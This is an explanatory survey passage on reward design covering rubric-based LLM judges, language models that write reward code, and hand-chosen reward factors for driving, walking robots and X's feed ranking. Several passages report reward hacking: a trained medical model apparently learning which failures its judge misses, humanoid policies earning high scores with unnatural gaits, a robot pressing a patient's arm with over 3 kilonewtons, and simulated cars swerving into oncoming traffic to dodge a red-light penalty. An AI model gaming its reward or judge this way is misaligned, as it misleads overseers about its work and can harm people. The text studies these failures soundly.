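The accuracy of rubric scores also depends on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash check students' chemistry answers against the criteria their teachers had used. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of verdicts, or 80.7% when given five graded examples. A much smaller model trained on such verdicts had reached 86.8%. In a test on chatbot answers, Gemini recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. This weakness is worrying because the judge's rewards tend to make answers longer.

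*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards. But the trained medical model seems to have learned which failures its judge misses. Before training, there were about a quarter of the physicians' criteria on which a judge from the same family passed the response and a stronger judge failed it. After training, this share rose to nearly half.

Rubrics are much easier to interpret than a reward model's single number. If a response earns 5 out of 10, the designer can see why, for example that it left out emergency advice. The designer can also find and rewrite a bad criterion, while fixing a reward model usually takes new data and retraining. Joint scoring has worked best in medicine so far, but it loses part of this advantage and is one of the hardest ways of combining verdicts to inspect. The judge reads named criteria but returns one number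 without showing how much each criterion counted.

A reward model usually takes less compute to run. It reads each response once, while separate scoring needs one judge call per criterion, as Shan and Shao point out. With 16 responses to a prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, that makes 120 calls instead of 16. Scoring all the criteria jointly needs only 16 calls, but the judge has to read the rubric each time. Yazdani and colleagues found that judging took longer than any other stage of training. They shortened each training step by about a quarter by checking only the half of the criteria they expected to be most informative, and came within 0.1 points of the standard method with full judging.

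Judging can still be inexpensive. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on it to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps on prompts with detailed instructions. The model's average rubric score from the judge used in training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. A different judge's scores on fresh responses showed a gain of only 0.023, which could be due to chance.

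## Language models that write reward code

A language model can write the reward function as a short program instead of scoring behaviour itself. The program is usually a weighted sum of named factors. The model then does the trial and error that most designers do by hand.

### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a loop that most of these systems share. The language model receives a task description and information about the simulator, often its source code with any existing reward removed. It writes several candidate rewards as Python functions. The system checks that the functions run, trains a separate policy with each one, and measures how well each policy does the task. It then keeps the best reward, or several good ones, and the model uses the results to write the next batch.

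The paper shows one round for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward programs, with factors such as "reach", "press" and "center", and all eight ran. After a million steps of training under each reward, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of test runs and the worst in 0%. A designer who asked the model for only one reward could have ended up with the best or the worst of them.

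The system kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how each factor had changed during training, and the model wrote a revised version. The model couldn't work out what to fix from the success rate alone. For example, if "reach" rises early in training while "press" stays near zero, the arm has probably learned to hover at the button, so the model can raise the weight on pressing.

### Eureka and other early systems

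This example used the method from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). In the original, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards per round for five rounds, and the researchers ran five separate searches per task. This meant training up to 400 policies for one task, which was feasible only because the simulator was very fast.

One of their examples is a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. An early reward added the distance between the fingertips and the object, which pays the hand for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a factor that grows as the fingers get closer, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

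reward = 0.5·rotation + 0.3·closeness − 0.2·spin

Eureka matched or beat the rewards written by the tasks' designers on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. The comparison favours Eureka in one way, because it chose its rewards using the same task score that the researchers used to compare results. However, the researchers kept training settings that other people had tuned for the human-written rewards.

When the search started from human-written rewards, it also improved on them. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

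*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a short description of the simulator's variables instead of its source code. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as or better than expert-written ones. A person could also watch a video of the trained policy and type a correction. When a four-legged robot told to lie down ended up the wrong way round, the user explained which way its body should face, and the next reward fixed this.

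Eureka needs a program that scores finished policies. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since anyone who can write a good score for driving could arguably write a good reward too. This is less of a problem when success is easy to detect but too rare to learn from, as when a robot has to insert a plug. For tasks such as driving, REvolve instead has people compare 30- to 40-second videos of two policies and turns their choices into Elo ratings. It also keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, and GPT-4 creates new ones by changing one factor of an existing reward or combining factors from two.

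*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges all the earlier attempts in a tree, so the search can return to a promising reward it had left behind. It gives the language model different instructions for adding or removing a factor and for adjusting the weights. The researchers compared methods on seven simulated tasks, using a scale on which the human-written reward scores 1 and training directly on the task score gives 0. With GPT-4o writing the rewards, RF-Agent averaged 2.68, an automatic version of REvolve 2.03, and Eureka 2.00.

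One task, opening a cabinet, inflates these averages. The human-written reward reached only 0.11 on it and the task score 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 becomes (0.79 − 0.04) / (0.11 − 0.04), or 10.7, on the new scale. Without that task, RF-Agent still comes first but by much less, averaging about 1.3 against 1.2 for Eureka and 1.1 for REvolve.

### Judging policies from video

A success rate can't distinguish a robot that pushes a package to its destination from one that throws it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces RDA, a system that selects rewards using a vision-language model's judgment of what the policy did.

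The VLM (GPT-5 in the experiments) first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes code for a reward with one factor per subtask. After training, it watches recordings of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score. The VLM then uses its explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

In one case, a simulated humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The policy leaned on the package with its torso instead. The VLM gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5, rewrote it to require both hands, and multiplied the reward for moving the package by

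min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If the left hand scores 0.8 for contact and the right hand 0.1, the robot now gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the package. Before this change, the policy already moved the package to the target every time. Over the later rounds, its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

The table gives averages over 12 tasks with a robot arm and four with a humanoid. Alignment is how well the behaviour matched the instruction, and success is the benchmark's own measure:

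| Reward | Arm: alignment | Arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

RDA's main advantage is better alignment on the humanoid tasks. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that its success rate is lower than Eureka's on some tasks. GPT-4.1, which graded the alignment, comes from the same developer as the VLM that guided the search, so the two models may fail to detect the same faults.

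A test on two tasks helps explain the gain. Adding the VLM's analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment. The VLM also received information besides video, since its comments on the package task cite numerical readings of hand contact.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, measured how much such readings help. They wanted a racing-game agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, the system trained policies under five of them, and a VLM compared the policies in pairs. One of the researchers then commented on the winning policy.

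The VLM's choices matched those of people who knew the game on 74% of comparisons when it had both video and data from the race, 71% with the data alone, and 63% with video alone. People agreed with each other on 79%.

Human comments also improved the results. In ten separate searches that used them, all ten final agents stayed within set limits on collisions and time off the track, and three finished in better positions on average than GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level agent. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy.

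*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) combines video feedback with a tree of past attempts. In a survey covering three unusual gaits, people preferred its behaviour to that of other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait. But a VLM's score needs checking. In the same study, a panel of VLMs gave another method's trotting robot 3.94 out of 5, although the robot scored 0% on a measure that combines staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness.

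### Six methods under the same conditions

Each of these systems did well in its developers' own tests, but the tests used different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing them fairly. It rebuilds 14 methods from interchangeable parts, so methods with the same design choice use the same code for it.

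The researchers ran six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, RDA, and two others called R* and CARD. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve ranked its rewards by the benchmarks' measures instead of by human choices, so the comparison tests REvolve's search but not its use of human feedback.

REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by a clear margin. RF-Agent led in its developers' tests but not in these. CARD did worse than the rest, but the gap was smaller than one might expect given that it used about a tenth as much training.

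Further rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure. They also measured how far four methods' rewards were from the benchmarks' own rewards, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. Across the 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. A smaller distance didn't predict a better policy. The search can find rewards that train good policies without recovering the reward a person wrote.

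They then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD, wherever it applied, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation

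With 30 tests, one of these could easily be due to chance. Many plausible ideas had no clear benefit, including showing the model the simulator's source code, giving it tips on reward design and maintaining a larger population of rewards. Reporting each factor separately didn't clearly help either, although removing such reports had lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6% on one set of tasks. Eureka's experiment used GPT-4, and a stronger model may need less guidance, but BIRD didn't test this by varying the model.

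The researchers also built a new method by adding a few simple choices to RDA, testing 24 combinations of these choices on four tasks. The method has two versions, one that ranks rewards by a VLM's judgment and one that ranks them by the benchmark's measure. The version using the benchmark's measure came first overall and the VLM version second, and they still held the top two places when the tasks used to develop them were excluded.

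### High scores for bad behaviour

All these rankings assume that a high benchmark score means good behaviour. To check this, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so in a natural way. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

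| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robots that help patients) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The weak correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have different causes. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark because the arm appeared to be in the right place, and the camera often couldn't show whether the tool was touching its target. The benchmark measures contact, so its scores probably reflect completion more accurately there. On HumanoidBench, people gave lower ratings because the benchmark rewards upright forward movement that they didn't consider walking. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the available reward,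 and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both scored about as well.

The most worrying example is a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences, so the simulator could detect the problem, but the score that guided the search gave it too little weight.

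There were only two raters, and both knew the project well. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54). The correlation for Assistax is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that harmful behaviour can receive a high score.

Replacing the score with a VLM doesn't solve this. On the policies with the highest benchmark scores, the VLM's ratings differed from those scores by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. If the VLM is wrong, it will become less useful as the policies improve, because it can't tell a good policy from a very good one. The VLM also scored clips that didn't show the relevant outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves.

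### What the designer still has to provide

These systems automate the choice of factors and weights, but their code, like ELEMENTAL's, still needs measured quantities as input. When Xie and colleagues moved a trained policy to a real robot arm, they had to estimate object positions with a depth camera and software that outlines objects in images. Hazra and colleagues assume that speedometers, odometers or vision software would supply the measurements for driving.

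Someone also has to tell the model what those quantities mean. For Gran Turismo, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues gave the model a list of the game's variables with their types and comments. They note that naming and describing the variables properly took effort.

The language model also chooses the weights, but not necessarily well. In the same study, the researchers adjusted only the weights of the rewards the model had written, to match its best one. The average correlation with that best reward rose to nearly 1, so the rewards had differed mostly in their weights. The model had picked those weights while writing the code, without tuning them separately. A designer could instead keep the generated factors and fit the weights to demonstrations, as ELEMENTAL does, or to people's comparisons.

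The designer also needs a reliable way to judge the policies, whether through a task score, a VLM or people. This matters more as the system tries more rewards, because keeping the highest-scoring of 40 rewards also favours policies that benefit from errors in the score. The scratching robot's designer could add a limit on contact force to both the reward and the test, but only after realising that force matters.

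## Applications that still rely on hand-chosen factors

Many researchers who train driving policies and walking robots in simulation still choose the reward factors and weights by hand. X (formerly Twitter) also uses hand-set weights to rank posts, although its formula is not a reinforcement learning reward.

Hand-chosen factors have an advantage when a computer can measure the relevant quantities exactly and with little computation, and when training needs billions of rewards. They also help when a camera can't show the quantities that matter, or when people need to adjust or audit the trade-offs. Driving and walking applications use them mainly because the quantities take little computation to measure. At X, a neural network estimates the quantities, so the main advantage of hand-set weights is that people can adjust them.

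### The Gigaflow reward

Many recent driving policies learn by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulated town and each car collects its own rewards. Much of this work follows Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published in 2025. Yin and colleagues note that it achieved the best results of its time on three driving benchmarks without any data from real roads. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) write in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that Gigaflow's developers also reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in a long self-play test.

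Gigaflow's reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen factors. Yin and colleagues use the same design in their simulator, Pictura, with an added penalty for speeding. Their version has eleven factors:

| Factor | When it applies | Size of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car reaches its next goal | 1 (reward) |
| Collision | The car hits another road user | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 per m/s of speed |
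| Off-road | The car leaves the road | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | The car crosses a stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Discomfort | Each step with harsh or jerky acceleration | 0 to 0.1 per limit exceeded |
| Speeding | Each step at more than 2 m/s over the limit | 0 to 1 |
| Lane direction | The car faces or drives against its lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane centre | The car is away from its preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
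| Forward motion | Each second above 2.5 m/s along the lane | 0.0025 (reward) |
| Reversing | Each second in reverse | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Time | Each second in motion | 0.000025 |

Only the goal and collision factors apply to pedestrians. *SHRED* (2026) goes further and gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards and rules of motion.

The last five factors are mild shaping terms. A car that drives forward in its lane throughout a 128-second run earns 0.32 for forward motion, less than a third of the reward for one goal. The speeding penalty is much larger than it looks because it applies at every step, ten times per second. At its full weight, a car loses 10 points for one second of speeding, while the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is at most 4 points (3 + 1). Anyone can work out this trade-off from the published formula, but finding it in a reward network would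 require testing many examples.

The collision penalty also looks lenient when a car that crashes is compared with one that stays parked, a check that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier driving rewards. A car that reaches five goals and then crashes at 10 metres per second scores about 5 − 4 = 1, while a parked car scores about 0. But a crash also stops the car for the rest of the run, so the car loses the reward for every goal it would have reached later. For a policy that can drive well, a crash therefore loses much more reward than the penalty alone.

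### Reward conditioning

The table gives ranges because the designers don't settle on one set of weights before training. At the start of each run, every car draws its own weights at random, and the policy receives them as part of its input. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, write the reward of car i as

Rᵢ = cᵢ₁·f₁ + cᵢ₂·f₂ + … + cᵢₙ·fₙ

where f₁ to fₙ are the factors and cᵢ₁ to cᵢₙ are the weights that car i drew. This technique is reward conditioning. The policy can learn to drive cautiously when its input shows a high collision weight and aggressively when it shows a low one.

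For the delivery robot, the best route was the long way round the crowd when the collision weight was −2 and the short cut when it was −0.5. A designer who trains with one fixed weight gets one of these behaviours and has to train again to get the other. A policy trained with reward conditioning can learn both, and the designer can then switch between them by changing one input.

Random reward weights also make the simulated drivers behave differently from one another. A policy trained only among careful drivers may not respond well when another car cuts in.

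Sisask and colleagues tested whether the weights changed behaviour. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them in a real car, and drew each car's collision weight uniformly between 0 and 1. Pairs of cars that both had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% expected by chance. Cars assigned a preference for driving slightly left or right of the lane centre mostly did so.

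But cars left the road more often only when the off-road weight was very low. Above 0.25, the weight made no visible difference, so raising it from 0.3 to 1 after training probably wouldn't make a car safer. The researchers suggest that a car gains so little by leaving the road that even a modest penalty prevents it.

Reward conditioning makes the weights cheaper to revise, but it can't add a factor that was missing from training.

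### Learning to drive from simple drawings

Gigaflow's policy receives exact facts about the cars and lanes around it, including cars that a real driver couldn't see. Pictura uses such facts to compute the reward but gives the policy only four camera views, drawn simply in flat coloured shapes.

Yin and colleagues trained this policy for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million kilometres of driving. They compared it with a policy that had the same reward and amount of training but received privileged state as input. They tested both on the training maps and on road layouts from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. The rates below are shares of cars:

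| Test | Camera views | Privileged state |
|---|---|---|
| Training maps: goals per car | 11.2 | 15.4 |
| Training maps: caused a collision | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Training maps: left the road | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Training maps: ran a red light | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Waymo layouts: reached the goal | 86% | 72% |
| Waymo layouts: caused a collision | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Waymo layouts: left the road | 1.4% | 6.7% |

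Since the reward was the same, the differences must come mainly from the policies' inputs. Traffic lights cover only a few pixels in the drawings, which may be why the camera policy ran more red lights (a rate of 0.058 against 0.009).

The Waymo result is more surprising because the policy with less information did better. The researchers think this is because the drawings look much the same on both sets of roads, while exact measurements such as lane spacing differ. However, the Waymo layouts contain no traffic lights, so this test does not cover the camera policy's greatest weakness.

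### The cost of billions of rewards

The simulator already tracks the cars' positions and speeds to move them, so computing the eleven factors takes only a little extra arithmetic.

As an illustration of what a reward model would cost instead, suppose it takes 0.1 seconds per call, which is faster than the progress score of Wu and colleagues. If training needs a reward at each of 50 billion steps and makes the calls one after another, they take

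50,000,000,000 × 0.1 seconds = 5 billion seconds ≈ 158 years

Pictura's training reached about 1.3 million steps per second on 32 graphics processors, so 50 billion steps would take about 11 hours. To keep up with training, the designer would need 130,000 copies of the reward model running in parallel.

The designer could also ask for only one score per full run of 1,280 steps, which would cut the 50 billion calls to about 39 million. Those calls would take 45 days if made one after another, so the approach is feasible with a modest number of copies. But a single score doesn't show which step caused a crash, so the policy would probably need more driving to learn the same thing.

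The computing time a reward model needs matters even to small teams. Sisask and colleagues trained one of their policies on about 200 billion steps, the equivalent of 630 years of driving, in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. A real robot arm, by contrast, makes so few attempts that a reward model can easily keep up.

### From drawings to camera images

*ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a driving policy trained on drawings of flat coloured shapes can learn to use realistic images, like those from a car's cameras, without a reward computed from images.

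They first trained a policy by self-play on drawn views for about 60 billion steps, with a Gigaflow-style reward and reward conditioning. They then gave it some practice in recorded traffic, where it drove one car while the others repeated their recorded movements.

In the last stage, the researchers paired each realistic camera image with a drawing of the same scene in flat shapes, made from labels that driving datasets already contain. They trained a new part of the network to turn each realistic image into the same internal description of the scene that the matching drawing produced. They kept the part that makes driving decisions fixed, so the same description would lead to the same actions.

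This stage uses no reward, so nobody had to work out from a photograph how far the car was from the lane centre.

The resulting policy, Argus, scored 84.2 out of 100 on the AlpaSim PAI benchmark, while the best competing camera system scored 78.4. That system learned from 1,800 hours of human driving, while Argus needed only 25 hours of realistic images. Argus still scored 80.1 with 2.2 hours of images.

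The researchers also trained a policy on privileged state and moved it to camera images in the same way. In simulation it scored 90.9, about the same as the 88.8 of the policy trained on drawings. After the move to camera images, the policy trained on drawings kept 95% of its score, while the one trained on privileged state kept only 66%. Both had learned from a reward based on exact state. This is good evidence that exact state can hurt transfer when used as a policy's input without causing the same problem when used in its reward.

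Tests with Pictura showed an example of the harm. The privileged policy sped up at blind corners when its inputs showed nothing behind them, which cameras can't detect, while the camera policy stayed slow.

Rowe and colleagues consider reinforcement learning from images too computationally demanding for large driving networks. They use the hand-written reward only to train a teacher with access to privileged state, then train a camera policy to imitate that teacher. On one shared benchmark, Argus scored 54.1 and their system scored 38.5. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to privileged state, but the result is consistent with the other evidence.

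Practice in recorded traffic raised the score of Argus's drawing-based policy on AlpaSim PAI from 61.1 to 89.3. Part of this gain may reflect a quirk of the test. The other cars repeat their recorded movements and don't slow down when the policy brakes, so a cautious car gets hit from behind. The recordings also include motorway speeds, which self-play did not cover.

The camera images in these tests were computer reconstructions of real scenes. Yin and colleagues leave testing on data from deployed cameras to future work, so it isn't yet clear how well Argus would drive a real car.

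### Traffic rules that are hard to write down

A hand-chosen factor can be wrong even when it is measured exactly. The simulator that Sisask and colleagues used represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection, and a car loses points for crossing it. Some cars learned to run the red light without a penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane to get around the line.

This reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because the test counted a violation if the light turned red before the car was fully inside the intersection, but the training reward did not. Adding a penalty for driving through the intersection on red would be a fairly easy way to discourage the swerving.

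The policy had more difficulty with giving way. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The reward had no factor for giving way, and the policy had apparently learned to avoid crashes without learning which car should go first.

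Adding the missing factor is the obvious remedy, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute it. The simulator contains both cars' positions and speeds at every moment, but no rule for determining whether one car gave way to the other, stopped for some other reason or arrived later.

They suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly adds a reward for human-like driving from a separate trained model. It warns that policies trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. A designer can thus keep the hand-written factors for collisions and speed and use a learned score for behaviour that is hard to define.

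### Walking robots

Rewards for humanoid robots used to have many more terms than those for cars. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that humanoid rewards often had more than 20 terms, including detailed rules about posture and where to place the feet. Each term has a weight, so a long list is difficult to tune.

They cut the list to fewer than ten. Their robots gain reward for:

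- moving and turning at the commanded speed
- lifting each foot to a suitable height during a step
- not having fallen, at every step

They lose reward for:

- straying far from a default pose
- turning the feet out of line or crossing them
- tilting the torso
- changing the motor commands abruptly

The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up longer. Knox and colleagues had suggested the same approach for collision penalties in driving, so that an agent early in training doesn't learn to do nothing.

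With this reward, two types of humanoid learned to walk in simulation in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They coped with rough ground and regular pushes, and the policies also worked on the real robots. The same list of factors worked with three learning algorithms. The experiments compared these algorithms but did not test the short list against a longer one, so they show that a short list is enough but not that it makes robots walk better.

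The list of factors can be even shorter if the robot has a good example to follow. *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) taught a humanoid to carry boxes, climb platforms and roll after a jump with only five terms. Two reward the robot for matching a reference motion, one for its own body and one for any object it handles. The other three penalize it for abrupt commands, exceeding joint limits and hitting itself.

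The reference motions come from recordings of people. A robot has different proportions, so software has to adapt each recording to its body, and earlier methods often left the feet sliding along the floor or the hands inside the box. Designers then added reward terms to compensate. Yang and colleagues instead removed these faults from the motions. Their method adjusts the robot's pose in each frame to keep its position relative to the object and the ground close to the original, while preventing the feet from sliding and the body from passing through things.

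To test whether this mattered, they trained policies on 39 difficult motions with the same reward and settings, changing only the software that adapted the recordings. A policy succeeded if it stayed close enough to its reference motion:

| Software that adapted the recordings | Carrying objects | Moving over terrain |
|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | 82% | 95% |
| PHC | 71% | 53% |
| GMR | 51% | 79% |
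| VideoMimic | 4% | 52% |

Better reference motions can therefore achieve what designers previously tried to achieve with extra reward terms. This doesn't necessarily reduce the total effort, because someone has to record the people and build the software, but nobody has to tune a new reward for each task.

One task, a backflip off a wall, did need a change. A person's foot bends to grip the wall, while the robot's foot is rigid and has to meet it at a flatter angle. The term for matching the reference motion would have penalised the flatter angle, so Yang and colleagues removed the part of the term that covered foot angle. They also allowed larger errors before a run ended. The real robot then landed the flip in all five attempts. They could make such a specific correction because the reward had a separate, named part for foot angle.

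### When a robot can't measure its own speed

In these walking rewards, the most important factor is whether the robot moves at the commanded speed. A simulator gives the robot's exact speed, but a humanoid learning on its own hardware has no sensor for it. Cameras around the room could track the robot, but it could then learn only in that room. Software can also estimate the speed from other sensors, but it needs careful calibration and can introduce errors and delays.

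Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, therefore chose a factor that the robot can measure. Humanoids carry an inertial measurement unit, a small sensor that registers acceleration and rotation. At each moment, their method works out what acceleration would bring the robot toward the commanded speed, and gives it a reward of

a · (2g − a) / m²

where a is the measured acceleration, g the target acceleration and m the maximum allowed acceleration. Both a and g are smoothed over about a quarter of a second, because the body speeds up and slows down within every step.

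The formula is a squared-error penalty, shifted so that a robot standing still (a = 0) receives zero reward. With g = 0.5 and m = 0.75, a robot that matches the target receives the maximum reward of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5625, or about 0.44. At twice the target acceleration, the reward is zero again, and above that it is negative.

The acceleration factor isn't enough on its own, since a robot walking at a steady speed has no acceleration. The method therefore adds up the measured accelerations to estimate the speed, and gives a second reward for keeping that estimate near its target. The acceleration factor has a weight of 10 and the speed factor a weight of 5. Falling carries a penalty of 2, and smaller terms encourage the robot to stay upright and move smoothly.

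In simulation, two types of humanoid learned to walk with 12 to 14 minutes of experience each and reached 0.48 metres per second, just below the commanded 0.5. They fell about 440 times while learning, which would still be hard on a real machine. Much of the fast learning came from stiffer joints and from reusing each movement as its mirror image. Without these two changes, the humanoids learned to walk within 83 minutes in only half of the runs. All the variants used the acceleration reward, so the experiments don't show how it compares with a reward based on true speed.

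The simulated sensor also had no errors. A real sensor has small errors that build up when the robot adds its readings together. For example, a constant error of 0.02 metres per second squared would produce a speed error of 0.24 metres per second over a 12-second run, nearly half the commanded speed. Bohlinger and Peters expect these errors to affect the speed factor and have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

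### Ranking posts on X

X published the code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), and updated it in May. X (2026) says in the accompanying notes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. A neural network based on the company's Grok language model uses what a user has liked, replied to and shared to determine which posts are relevant.

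Yet the final score is still a weighted sum. For each post, the network predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying, muting the author or reporting the post. The system then computes

score = w₁·P(action 1) + w₂·P(action 2) + … + w₁₅·P(action 15)

The weights are positive for actions like replying and negative for blocking, muting and reporting.

This is a ranking objective, not a reinforcement learning reward. The system uses the score to sort posts, and the code notes don't describe a policy that learns by raising it. But whoever sets the weights faces the same problem as a reward designer, because they must decide how much predicted annoyance a predicted reply can offset.

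The notes don't give the values of the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about a later version of the code, puts them at 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. By then, the network was making about 60 predictions per post. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.02% chance of reporting it. The score from these three actions is

0.5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0002 = 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.047 = 0.053

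If the chance of a report doubles to 0.04%, the score falls to 0.006.

The blog post explains that the weights apply to predictions about a single viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. Some people were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also much rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking.

Separate weights let X change a trade-off without retraining the network. According to the same post, X raised the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and reduces the score of each further post by the same author. Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023 and soon updated its weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What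 does it tell us?* notes that platforms adjust such weights frequently.

Published weights also let outsiders see that a report counts against a post and by how much, but not whether the network's predictions are accurate or fair to different users. Accuracy matters because, in the example, a change of 0.02 percentage points in one prediction removed almost the whole score. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* expresses doubt that releasing part of the code will make the ranking clear, partly because the role of the Grok model remains uncertain. The May update included a small trained version of the network that anyone can run, but its predictions may differ from those behind the live feed.
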